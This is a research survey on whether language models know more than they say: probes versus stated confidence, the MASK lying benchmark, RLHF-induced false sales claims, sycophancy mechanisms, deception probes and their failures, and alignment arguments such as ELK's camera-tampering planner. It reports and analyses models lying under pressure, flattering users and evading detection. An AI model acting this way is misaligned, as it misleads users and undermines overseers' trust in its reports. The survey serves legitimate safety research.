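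Stated confidence is still unreliable in much stronger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest error, at 0.103. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses and reports its chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found commercial models overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, although reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates.

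A probe of a model's hidden states can be better calibrated than the model's stated confidence without ranking forecasts any better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the two ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the probe's average calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. Rescaling the stated confidence could remove most of the difference in calibration.

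*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the direction that predicts whether an answer is right is almost at right angles to the direction that controls stated confidence. Steering the stated confidence toward the internal estimate reduced calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. A model can therefore report its confidence badly even when a good estimate is available internally. The question here is whether this separation persists or weakens in larger models.

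### A measurement that would settle the question

A direct test needs at least four sizes of one model family, all trained the same way and asked the same questions. Researchers would sample answers from every model, grade them, and calculate an internal and an external score on the same answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses this paired design to compare a probe with stated confidence in one Qwen model and one Ministral model. The probe did better on every measure, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison across sizes to see whether the gap widens.

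The external score should come from a trained classifier, which *Inside-Out* lacked, with semantic entropy and stated confidence among its inputs. Otherwise, the gap might grow only because a weak baseline improved more slowly than the probe. The researchers would also need to choose the probe's layer separately for each model, using questions outside the test set, because a fixed layer can miss the signal.

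AUROC would be a better unit than AURAC, but each model gets different questions wrong, so a change in AUROC could reflect a change in which errors remain. To check for this, the researchers could give every model the same right and wrong answers to each question and compute K, the measure from *Inside-Out* that compares only answers to the same question. The questions would have to be hard enough that neither score came close to 1 in the largest model.

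The easiest first step would be to compute semantic entropy for the 14B and 32B models in *DRIFT*. At 7B, the detector's AUROC on MMLU-Pro was 0.130 higher than that of semantic entropy. A clearly larger lead at 32B would be the first direct support for the paper's hypothesis, and the stronger external score could then be used to check whether the information behind the extra lead was really missing from the output.

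## False statements under instruction, pressure and preference training

A model can also make a false statement when it could easily produce the true one, because an instruction calls for the false statement, a user seems to want it, or training rewarded it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, models failed to recall facts they had stored, and thinking often brought out the answer. When the cause is instead an instruction or an incentive, the model may give the true answer when asked a neutral question, and teaching it more facts does not remove the cause.

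Instructions can also produce a larger gap between a probe's AUROC and that of the model's replies than failures of access normally do. Uninformative replies have an AUROC of 0.5, so even a perfect probe can exceed them by only 0.5. If a model follows an instruction to label true statements false and false ones true, its replies have an AUROC of 0, and a perfect probe would give a gap of 1. This gap depends on the instruction and on how well the model obeys it, so it doesn't measure how much the model leaves unstated in ordinary use.

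### Beliefs and statements in MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models contradict their own answers when a prompt gives them a reason to. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The model first gets a human-written pressure prompt that makes a false statement useful. For the poverty rate, this could be a request to draft a press statement for an official who wants the figure to look low.

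The researchers then ask about the same fact three times in a neutral way, adding two indirect questions for yes/no facts. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the researchers treat the model as having no belief about that fact. A judge model converts each response into a value, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the values. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, but evasive replies and cases without a belief do not. The researchers measure accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth, so a model can be honest and wrong.

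*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. They include requests for invented statistics, requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and conversations in which the model can stand by an earlier falsehood. In another, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.

Lying normally requires an intent to mislead. To build in this intent, Ren and colleagues chose prompts in which the text could plausibly deceive someone, but they did not test for it separately. As a check, they asked GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied in its earlier replies, and its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. The automated labels agreed with human labels in 86.4% of 150 sampled cases, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

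MASK compares two of a model's outputs and does not use hidden states. It treats the answer that the model gives under a neutral prompt as the model's "belief". Calderon and colleagues also compared two outputs, one produced with the source text and one without it.

### Lying rates and training compute

The table gives the share of examples on which each model lied.

| Model | Lies |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% |
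| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4% |
| o3-mini | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5% |
| Grok 2 | 63.0% |

None of these models was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples. All of them date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates do not describe current systems.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models from five families by the amount of computation used to train them. As training compute increased, accuracy rose strongly (rank correlation 0.873) and the honesty score, which is 1 minus the share of lies, fell (−0.599). The researchers conclude that scale makes models more accurate but not more honest.

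The scoring may explain part of the fall in honesty. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief about the fact, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. Suppose two models each lie about half of the facts on which they have a belief. If the smaller one has beliefs about 50% of the facts and the larger one about 90%, their lying rates are 25% and 45%, although they are equally willing to lie. The comparison also mixes models from companies with different training methods. Llama 3.1 405B has one of the lowest lying rates in the table despite being very large. It is safer to conclude that more compute did not by itself make these models honest than that it made them dishonest.

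Other results are also consistent with an incentive causing the false statements. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points in Llama-2-7B and 8.8 points in Llama-2-13B. The instruction supplied no facts, so the models must already have had better answers available in those cases. Models that preferred honest outcomes in hypothetical choices also tended to lie less often (correlation −0.52).

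### Claims after training on human preferences

Developers often fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people rate highly. If people prefer good news, RLHF can reward false statements that nobody asked for. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this effect in a simulated shop. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced with indifference to truth.

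The Bullshit Index measures how far a model's claims are independent of its beliefs:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the model claims a statement is true and 0 if it claims the statement is false, $p$ is the model's belief that the statement is true, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. Because the formula ignores the sign of $r$, a model that reliably claims the opposite of its belief also scores near 0. Liang and colleagues treat this as lying, which still depends on the truth.

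To measure $p$, they ask the model a multiple-choice question and take the probability of the first token of its answer. This is a token probability, so it counts as external knowledge as defined here. The index compares these probabilities with the model's statements to a customer and does not use hidden states.

In the shop, a customer asks for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant has private information about the cheapest item. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B claimed that the cheapest item had the feature.

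| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On the original version of the shopping benchmark, the index rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The token probabilities did not show a matching loss of knowledge. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it.

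The index also rises when a model requires less confidence before making a claim, so a rise could have causes other than indifference. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it claims "true" whenever its belief is above a cut-off. Its claims then depend only on its beliefs. Yet lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the index from 0.13 to 0.48, with the model now claiming "true" 90% of the time.

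Averaged over the table's three rows, the model made positive claims in 40% of cases before RLHF and 83% after. In the idealized model, a shift of that size raises the index by about 0.20. This is only a rough guide, because the real beliefs may be spread differently and the index comes from other scenarios. The trained model still made positive claims most often when the feature was present and least often when it was absent, so a good part of the change could be a displaced threshold, like the one that made Qwen3-0.6B answer YES to every logic question. A customer would be misled either way, but a displaced threshold leaves more recoverable information in the output.

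The training in this experiment rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other kinds of preference training. Satisfaction improved, and more than 80% of the trained model's replies received the top rating. The model also made more true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The harm these statements did to customers' decisions nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale. MASK would miss these cases because it counts only explicit falsehoods.

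### Where a user's opinion changes the answer

Models trained to please people may also agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called sycophancy. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for its source in the models' hidden states. They gave MMLU exam questions to seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. They would have missed some of the questions anyway, so not all of these answers conceal knowledge.

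To see where the opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues used a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's final readout to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer from there:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}\big(W \cdot \text{Norm}(h_l)\big)$$

The hidden state at layer $l$ is $h_l$, Norm is the model's last rescaling step, $W$ holds the vocabulary vectors, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

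In its early layers, Llama 3.1 8B doesn't clearly favor either the correct option or the user's option. Runs with and without a user opinion diverge at around layers 16 to 19, after which the model favors the user's option if the user gave an opinion and the correct option otherwise.

Wang and colleagues themselves observe that, when the prompt contains an opinion, a strong preference for the correct option never forms. "Overridden" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the model settles on the correct answer and then drops it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this account by finding that the opinion enters the last token's hidden state before the logit lens can read any answer there.

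*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes something closer to an override in Gemma-2-9B. When a hint from a "board-certified physician" names a wrong answer, the answer probabilities stay close to their no-hint values until layer 28, where the correct answer's probability collapses. The corresponding layer is 17 in Llama-3.1-8B and 29 in Qwen3-8B. In Gemma, hints from less authoritative sources did not raise the wrong answer's probability above the correct one's. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the user's claimed expertise changed agreement by at most 4.4 points within any model, so the prompt's wording probably matters a good deal.

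Wang and colleagues also replaced the hidden state in a run that included an opinion with the state from a neutral run, which reduced Llama's agreement by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, the last layer, where the hidden state almost determines the next token. This is close to swapping the answers themselves, and it doesn't explain how the opinion influenced the model.

The logit lens also misses information that is not yet in the form used for output. A trained probe might still find the correct answer there, which would show a gap even if no preference for that answer ever reached the readout. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) trained such a probe on hidden states from questions without pressure and applied it to the same questions with pressure. In the paper's worked example, the probe on the final layer picked the wrong answer with 81% confidence. If this is typical, pressure changes the internal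 signal along with the answer, leaving no gap between them.

However, the probe may have learned only to predict the letter the model is about to write, which is the same as the correct letter whenever the model answers correctly. Park and colleagues trained separate probes for the correct letter and the model's answer. Doing the same on prompts with misleading opinions would show whether the model still represents the correct answer.

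### Error signals in twelve models

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, makes the stronger claim that models detect the user's error and still agree. This single-author preprint examines attention heads, the units in each layer that move information between tokens, in 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differs between true and false statements, and again by how much it differs between prompts where the user's opinion is correct and prompts where it is incorrect. The two rankings used different questions but shared 40% to 87% of their top heads.

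Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging plain facts stayed at about 70%. The heads must therefore normally help keep the model from agreeing with wrong opinions, which partly answers the worry that probes find information the model never uses. The same test is less informative in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy was 50% before and after silencing. Guessing would give that score on a balanced true/false test, so the model may have had no knowledge to lose.

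The paper's title is accurate only if the error signal is present when the model agrees. The head rankings do not establish this, because they average over prompts with a wrong opinion whether or not the model agreed with it. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with wrong opinions only 3.5% of the time, so its averages must mostly reflect prompts where it did not agree. A direct test would compare the signal between prompts where a model agreed and prompts where it did not.

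In Pandey's training experiments, fine-tuning against sycophancy cut agreement from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. The AUROC of probes trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on factual statements changed by less than 0.026. The output became much more truthful while this internal signal hardly changed, so training can narrow the gap by improving external knowledge alone.

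Meta's update from Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B had a similar effect. Agreement fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey says that such training masks the circuit without removing it. But "masks" implies a hidden fault, and these heads help the model resist errors, so a successful update should keep them. Removing the sycophancy direction from the hidden states raised agreement by 27 percentage points in the newer model and by 10.5 in the older one. The larger rise may mean that the update taught the model to rely more on its error signal, although agreement also had more room to rise in the newer model.

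Agreement did not increase steadily with size: it was 28% in Gemma-2-2B and 10.5% in Gemma-2-27B, and it differed by a factor of ten between two versions of the same 70B Llama model. Later training seems to matter at least as much as scale. Pandey also applied the logit lens to three models and found that an excess signal in the middle layers shrank from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B. A late override may be more typical of small models, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

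### Deception probes by model size

Some researchers train probes to detect deception itself. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models to write arguments for right and wrong answers to MMLU questions. They then trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token to distinguish the two kinds of argument. According to their summary, the probes were at chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70% to 80% accuracy in models with 7 billion or more, and exceeded 90% in versions trained to reason. In the detailed results, however, accuracy for models below 3 billion parameters was under 70% but not exactly at chance, and the 90% figure comes from a single reasoning model with 7 billion parameters.

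Part of this increase may come from larger models following the instruction better. Boxo and colleagues classified 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. They filtered out arguments that did not follow the instructions, but larger models may still write more consistently one-sided arguments, which would be easier to classify. They also describe the probes as competitive with GPT-4o models that read only the text, so some of the signal was visible in the arguments. A higher probe score therefore does not mean that the larger models left more unsaid.

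*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found no such increase in Gemma 3. A system prompt told each model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and a probe predicted which instruction the model had received. The table shows the probe's AUROC on the standard test and its average AUROC across eight unusual answer styles.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
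| Standard test | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Changed style | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the standard test, the score is nearly perfect even for the 1B model, whereas Boxo and colleagues reported chance-level performance at 1.5B. The task affects the result more than size does. When the style changes, the signal appears to be worst in the largest model. Kumar attributes this to the probe's narrow training data, since a probe trained on several styles scored 0.983 at 27B and 0.979 at 4B on styles it had not seen.

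The choice of layer seems to matter even more. For that second experiment, Kumar moved the 27B probe from layer 27 to layer 34. At the new layer, a probe trained without the extra styles averaged about 0.92 across the same eight styles, up from 0.485. The equivalent 4B probe averaged about 0.91. Changing the layer alone therefore removes most of the apparent collapse at 27B and most of the difference between the two sizes. Picking each model's layer on a single easy test can produce a false trend with model size.

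The probe also detected the instruction to lie rather than false answers. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model answered correctly despite being told to lie, and at the two sizes that Kumar checked, the probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies. Detecting the instruction may be useful for monitoring, but it does not show that the model represented the true answer. The probe also transferred poorly to examples based on MASK, where its AUROC at 27B was 0.147, far below chance.

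One comparison in Kumar's paper is only weak evidence that the gap widens with model size. The probe's lead over a classifier that counts words in the answers grew from 0.442 at 1B to 0.522 at 27B. The probe was already at its ceiling, so the whole change came from the word classifier, whose AUROC fell from about 0.56 to 0.48. A classifier that does no better than guessing is a poor measure of what the answers reveal, since a reader who knew the facts could recognize many of the false answers immediately.

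### Content that a model could put into words

A probe score does not show whether a model could report the information that the probe reads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic look for the part of the hidden states that a model can express in words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the distinction between this part and the rest to one in people, who can describe a plan to go shopping but are unaware of the brain processing that adjusts their posture.

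The researchers use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how an internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", and the researchers call this set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's researchers, and some of the findings it covers came in response to their questions.

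The logit lens applies the final readout directly to an earlier layer, so it detects only content that is already in the form of an answer. The J-lens uses a broader definition of reportable content, since it can also detect a concept that would influence the output later. Neither method needs labels for right and wrong answers, so both avoid a common objection to supervised probes.

A concept that a model is ready to verbalize need not be true. After a user suggests a wrong answer, the model may be as ready to output that answer as the correct one. Researchers could check the J-space while a model gives a false answer under pressure, to tell whether it lacks access to the correct answer or has an incentive not to give it. If the correct answer is there, the model probably could have stated it, and the pressure is the more likely cause of the false answer. If a supervised probe can find the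 correct answer but the J-lens cannot, the model may have no ready way to express it, and removing the pressure might not be enough.

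## What the gap would imply about internal values and behavior

If an incentive can keep a model from stating a truth contained in its hidden states, an incentive might also keep it from acting on a value contained there. The gap between internal and external knowledge would then matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want.

1. Larger models represent the truth more clearly.
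2. Their statements do not keep up with that improvement.
3. A clearer representation therefore need not gain more control over what a model does.
4. So a model could represent human values better and better while something else governs its behavior.

In this argument, a model represents a value if a probe can distinguish, from the model's hidden states, actions people would approve of from actions they would condemn. A model could meet that condition and still have no preference for the approved actions.

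### Older routes to the same conclusion

People worried about advanced AI reached the fourth step long before there were modern language models to probe. By 2013 they were illustrating it with a genie that is clever enough to understand a wish, strong enough to grant it and free of malice. Someone asks it to fulfill her values and gets a catastrophe, because the genie knows what she meant but pursues something else. Critics objected that a machine that took "maximize human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a drug drip would be too confused about the world to be dangerous. Those who were worried replied that programmers have to give the machine its goals before it is clever enough to understand what they intended, and that understanding this later gives it no reason to replace its old goals with the intended ones.

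Language models learn a great deal from ordinary text about what people value before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Developers can therefore aim that training at an existing representation of those values, but they still have to connect the representation to behavior.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, comes closest to the experiments on probes. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted images look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model "knows" about the tampering (the quotation marks are the report's), but the images do not reveal it. According to the announcement of a talk by Christiano, a model may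 acquire such knowledge because it improves its predictions. For example, a model that has to predict the next frame of a video may work out the positions and velocities of objects. Christiano argues that drawing this knowledge out would solve much of the problem of deploying models safely, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

The report's problem concerns facts. People supply the values and would reject the tampering if the model told them about it. The problem therefore requires something like the first three steps but not the fourth.

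In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects some AI system to become able to master fields far outside its training, such as bioengineering, without its good behavior carrying over. He calls this the sharp left turn. He argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so many parts of training push a system toward competence, while nothing comparable pushes its goals toward ours. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but people invented condoms once they were clever enough to understand this, because passing on their genes had not become their goal.

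Soares also says in advance that he considers a language model's good answers to moral questions little evidence either way, and that he expects scores on alignment tests to improve before the turn comes. He concedes that this makes his view inconvenient to test. It also makes his view compatible with either a widening or a narrowing knowledge gap, so neither result can count for much in its favor.

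### The case that alignment generalizes further

Millidge (2024) takes the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. He argues that outcomes are easier to judge than to bring about, so a system's grasp of human values should extend to situations it cannot yet create.

Millidge's main empirical argument comes from RLHF, where a reward model scores replies and training pushes the language model toward high scores. The reward model is often only a small network, or a single linear layer, that predicts human preferences from a language model's hidden states, which makes it a probe. It works despite its small size and the little effort spent on it, which suggests that the hidden states already hold most of the information it needs. Millidge adds that language models distinguish ethical from unethical situations about as well as people do, because their training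 text is full of human judgments.

He also thinks uncertainty is easier to handle when judging than when acting. A judge that is unsure about an outcome can assume it is bad and will usually do fine. An agent has no such simple rule, because reaching a particular result in an unpredictable world requires it to explore and to guard against its own uncertainty in the right way. Theoretical results support this view, since checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Finally, he argues that far more people can criticize an outcome than could have achieved a better one, and that young children know what they want, even in new situations, well before they can get it.

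Millidge says he does not fully understand how training instills values in a system that partly plans and partly acts from learned habit. He also warns that a language model optimized hard against a reward model may find weak spots in it, especially when the language model is much more powerful.

Most of these arguments support extending the first step from truth to values, meaning that a model can easily come to represent what people approve of. They are weaker against the later steps. Davidson and colleagues found that models learned to verify invented facts before they could state them. Judging came first there too, but that order produces a gap between what a model represents and what it says. The two sides also mean different things by "alignment". Millidge mostly means the ability to judge outcomes, and Soares means what a system aims for, so both could be right.

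The reward model is the exception because it also bears on the third step. Developers can use it to read a judgment out of hidden states and train a model's output to satisfy that judgment. A clearer representation may not gain control over output by itself, but developers can give it that control through training. Which judgment gains control depends on what the raters reward. In *Machine Bullshit*, rewarding customers' immediate satisfaction made false claims more common.

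### Whether good motives survive new options

Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, tries to reconcile the two positions. He grants that people can have preferences about things they are unable to do. For instance, he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. For him, the question is whether an AI's good motives would last if it kept learning on its own without limit, generating ideas, keeping those that make sense and building on them. Each round would give it options and concepts that its training never covered.

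Byrnes illustrates this by replacing evolution with a designer called Ev, who gives early humans drives that lead them to reproduce very successfully in Africa 100,000 years ago. She returns today to find ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives have hardly changed, but people have invented so many new ways to satisfy them that their behavior no longer serves her purpose. AI developers can supervise their systems much more closely than Ev did, and can try to make the intended goal explicit. Byrnes does not think such plans are certain to fail, but he leans toward pessimism.

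A reader replied that developers give language models a far more detailed account of human wishes than Ev gave her humans, including case law, philosophy and millions of anecdotes. The reader added that gradual progress lets developers correct each generation's faults before building the next. Byrnes answered that the dispute is about a transition that had not happened yet. He thought the models released by early 2025 did not learn in this open-ended way to any significant degree, so observing them could not settle the dispute.

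*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire, describes a mechanism that would support the pessimistic view. A model that has picked up the false rule that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with 2 will eventually get a wrong answer that conflicts with other results or makes a program fail. It can then trace the error and drop the rule. If training meant to make a model nice has also taught it to want to make people psychologically dependent on it, the model may notice this desire, but it won't run into errors like these that show the desire is a mistake. Whether it tries to change depends on what it already wants. According to the post, a model could want to hold the values its trainers intended, but training would first have to instill that desire.

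If this is right, gaps about facts and gaps about values should behave differently. Experience corrects factual errors and may also reward a model for using what it knows, but it does not correct a slightly wrong value in the same way. A gap in knowledge would then not be evidence of a gap in values, and a knowledge gap that closed as models grew would be no reassurance about values either. The post supports its mechanism with reasoning and the example of human evolution, not with measurements.

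OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between general training on text and the later training of the model's conduct. The choice of documents affected behavior on tests close to the training material, but the difference disappeared as the tests became less similar to it, and the two versions scored about the same on more realistic chat and agent tests. That fits the worry that training in good conduct can remain shallow. But the effects of the misaligned documents also failed to carry over, so the result gives no sign that bad values spread more easily than good ones. OpenAI presents it as an early negative result for this model and expects that other kinds of midtraining might generalize better.

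### What carries over from facts to values

Some evidence supports the first step of the argument for simple statements. For example, Bao and colleagues found that the larger models they tested handled negated facts better, though Poulis and colleagues found no comparable gain on harder factual tasks. Studies conflict on the second step. Even if both steps are true, their implications depend on why the statements fall behind.

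Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question because of a misplaced threshold, and GPT-5, when allowed to think, could state many facts it had otherwise failed to recall. Neither failure came from an aim that competed with telling the truth. Similar faults could occur with values. A model might rank requests correctly by how harmful they are but refuse too few of them, or it might overlook someone's interests until it thinks the problem through. The first fault could be dangerous, but moving one threshold would largely fix it. Neither fault would show that some other aim controls the model.

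Only cases where a model represents the truth but an incentive leads it to say otherwise resemble a value that the model represents but does not act on. The false press statements in MASK and the sales claims in *Machine Bullshit* are such cases, but they make the "something else" in the fourth step look fairly ordinary. A model that drafts a misleading press statement is following the prompt, as developers train models to do. Helpfulness, another value that people tried to instill, overrode honesty, and an instruction to be honest reduced this effect somewhat. These cases show that one trained value can override another, and they are weaker evidence for a goal that nobody intended.

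A model that tends to state what it knows about geography has not shown any tendency to act on what it knows about harm. Knowing what people value is a capability, like knowing what is true, because it is knowledge of facts about people. A swindler may understand a victim's wishes very well and still act against them. Stating what is true and acting on what people value are separate dispositions, and training shapes them with different examples and rewards.

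A small calculation shows how little a knowledge gap might prove. The numbers are invented. Suppose we begin at even odds on whether a model's values constrain its behavior only loosely. Suppose too that a widening knowledge gap would appear in 90% of cases where they do so loosely, and in 80% of cases where they do so firmly, because faults of access are common in both. Observing the gap then raises the probability of loose constraint from 50% to

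$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

Now suppose that researchers first correct the threshold, let the model think and fix every other access fault they can find. If a gap remained in 30% of the loose cases and 10% of the firm ones, observing it would raise the probability of a loose case to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. The gap becomes useful evidence only after these repairs, and even then it depends on a link between the two domains, which researchers should not assume.

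The fourth step is only the claim that a model *could* represent values that don't govern it. The genie argument already showed this was possible without experiments, and a knowledge gap adds little. Studying values directly is a better way to learn how likely it is.

### Stated values and chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared the values that models profess with the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to get 132 settings, and paired each setting with 56 values from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. For each pair, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions. For example, one action that expresses "social power" in health is to choose the family's health care provider and make sure everyone complies.

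Each model rated its agreement with a value and then, in a separate prompt, chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues averaged the responses over eight wordings of each task and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree". They then used the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the ratings matched the choices. The table gives each model's average score over the 12 countries.

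| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.18 |

These scores look worse than the behavior behind them. GPT-4o-mini's statement and action disagreed in 1,144 of 7,392 cases, or 15.5%, so they matched in more than five cases out of six. The F1 score is much lower because of how it counts. Shen and colleagues coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, and with that coding F1 normally ignores the cases in which a model agrees both times:

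$$F_1 = \frac{2d}{2d + m}$$

Let $d$ be the number of cases in which the model both rejects the value and chooses the action against it, and $m$ the number of mismatches. With $m = 1{,}144$, a score of 0.56 implies that $d$ is roughly 740, a tenth of all cases. Counting the agreements instead would give the same responses a score of about 0.91. A model that rarely rejects values can therefore have a very low F1 even with few mismatches.

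Some of the mismatches may also come from faulty test items, since a consistent model can appear to contradict itself if an action does not express the value it should. People with relevant cultural backgrounds checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88% of them correct, so faulty items could explain a good part of GPT-4o-mini's 15.5%.

The scores do not consistently rise or fall with model size. Gemma-2-9B scores slightly higher than Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o-mini scores higher than GPT-4o, which is presumably the larger model. GPT-4o-mini's score also varies by country, from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines.

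Choosing between two written actions is very different from acting. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) came closer to testing action by having models give advice. Its 4,941 scenarios describe personal dilemmas without naming any values. A model first labeled each of ten Schwartz values as one to encourage, discourage or leave neutral when advising the person. It then wrote its advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. A second language model judged which values the advice supported. The table shows how well the advice matched the labels on the same 500 scenarios, again as an F1 score, this time averaged over the three labels.

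| Model | Direct advice | After reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the match in three of the four models and raised it in Gemini 3 Flash. Rakshit and colleagues call the three declines "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that the models cite values in their reasoning that their advice doesn't reflect. In GPT-4o, stimulation, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice, while security and universalism more often appeared in both. The researchers suggest that RLHF teaches models to express socially acceptable values and leave out the others, but they did not test this.

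The scoring treats silence about a value as neutrality. If a model says achievement should be encouraged and then gives advice that doesn't mention it, that is scored as a mismatch. This may explain much of the gap, because a normal reply can hardly take a position on ten values. A second measure limits how much of the gap can be contradiction. On a scale where 0 means that the advice matches every stated value and 1 means that it reverses every one, GPT-4o's direct advice scored 0.169 over the full set of scenarios, so it reversed at most 17% of its stated values. If every mismatch were instead a single step, such as silence about a value the model had endorsed, the same score would mean a mismatch on about a third of the values.

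The judge also adds noise. Its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rakshit and colleagues also found that rewriting the finished advice brought it closer to a target set of values than repairing the reasoning did. But the rewriting system uses the study's own judge to find what needs changing, so some improvement on that judge's scores is almost guaranteed.

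This study shows no clear effect of size either. Llama-3.1-8B's direct advice matched its stated values slightly better than GPT-4o's did. More importantly, both studies compare one output with another. A model may state values that differ from the ones it represents, so a mismatch between its statements and actions doesn't show whether it failed to act on a value it represents.

### Evidence that would bear on the inference

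A direct test needs three measurements on the same cases: what a model represents, what it says when nothing is at stake, and what it does when it has a reason to act against that answer. Suppose an agent could finish a task faster by deleting another team's files. Researchers could train a probe on other scenarios to recognize harmful actions, apply it to the model's hidden states just before the agent acts, and separately ask the model whether the deletion would be wrong. They would then vary the reward for finishing quickly, record whether the agent deletes the files, and repeat the test on several sizes of one model family.

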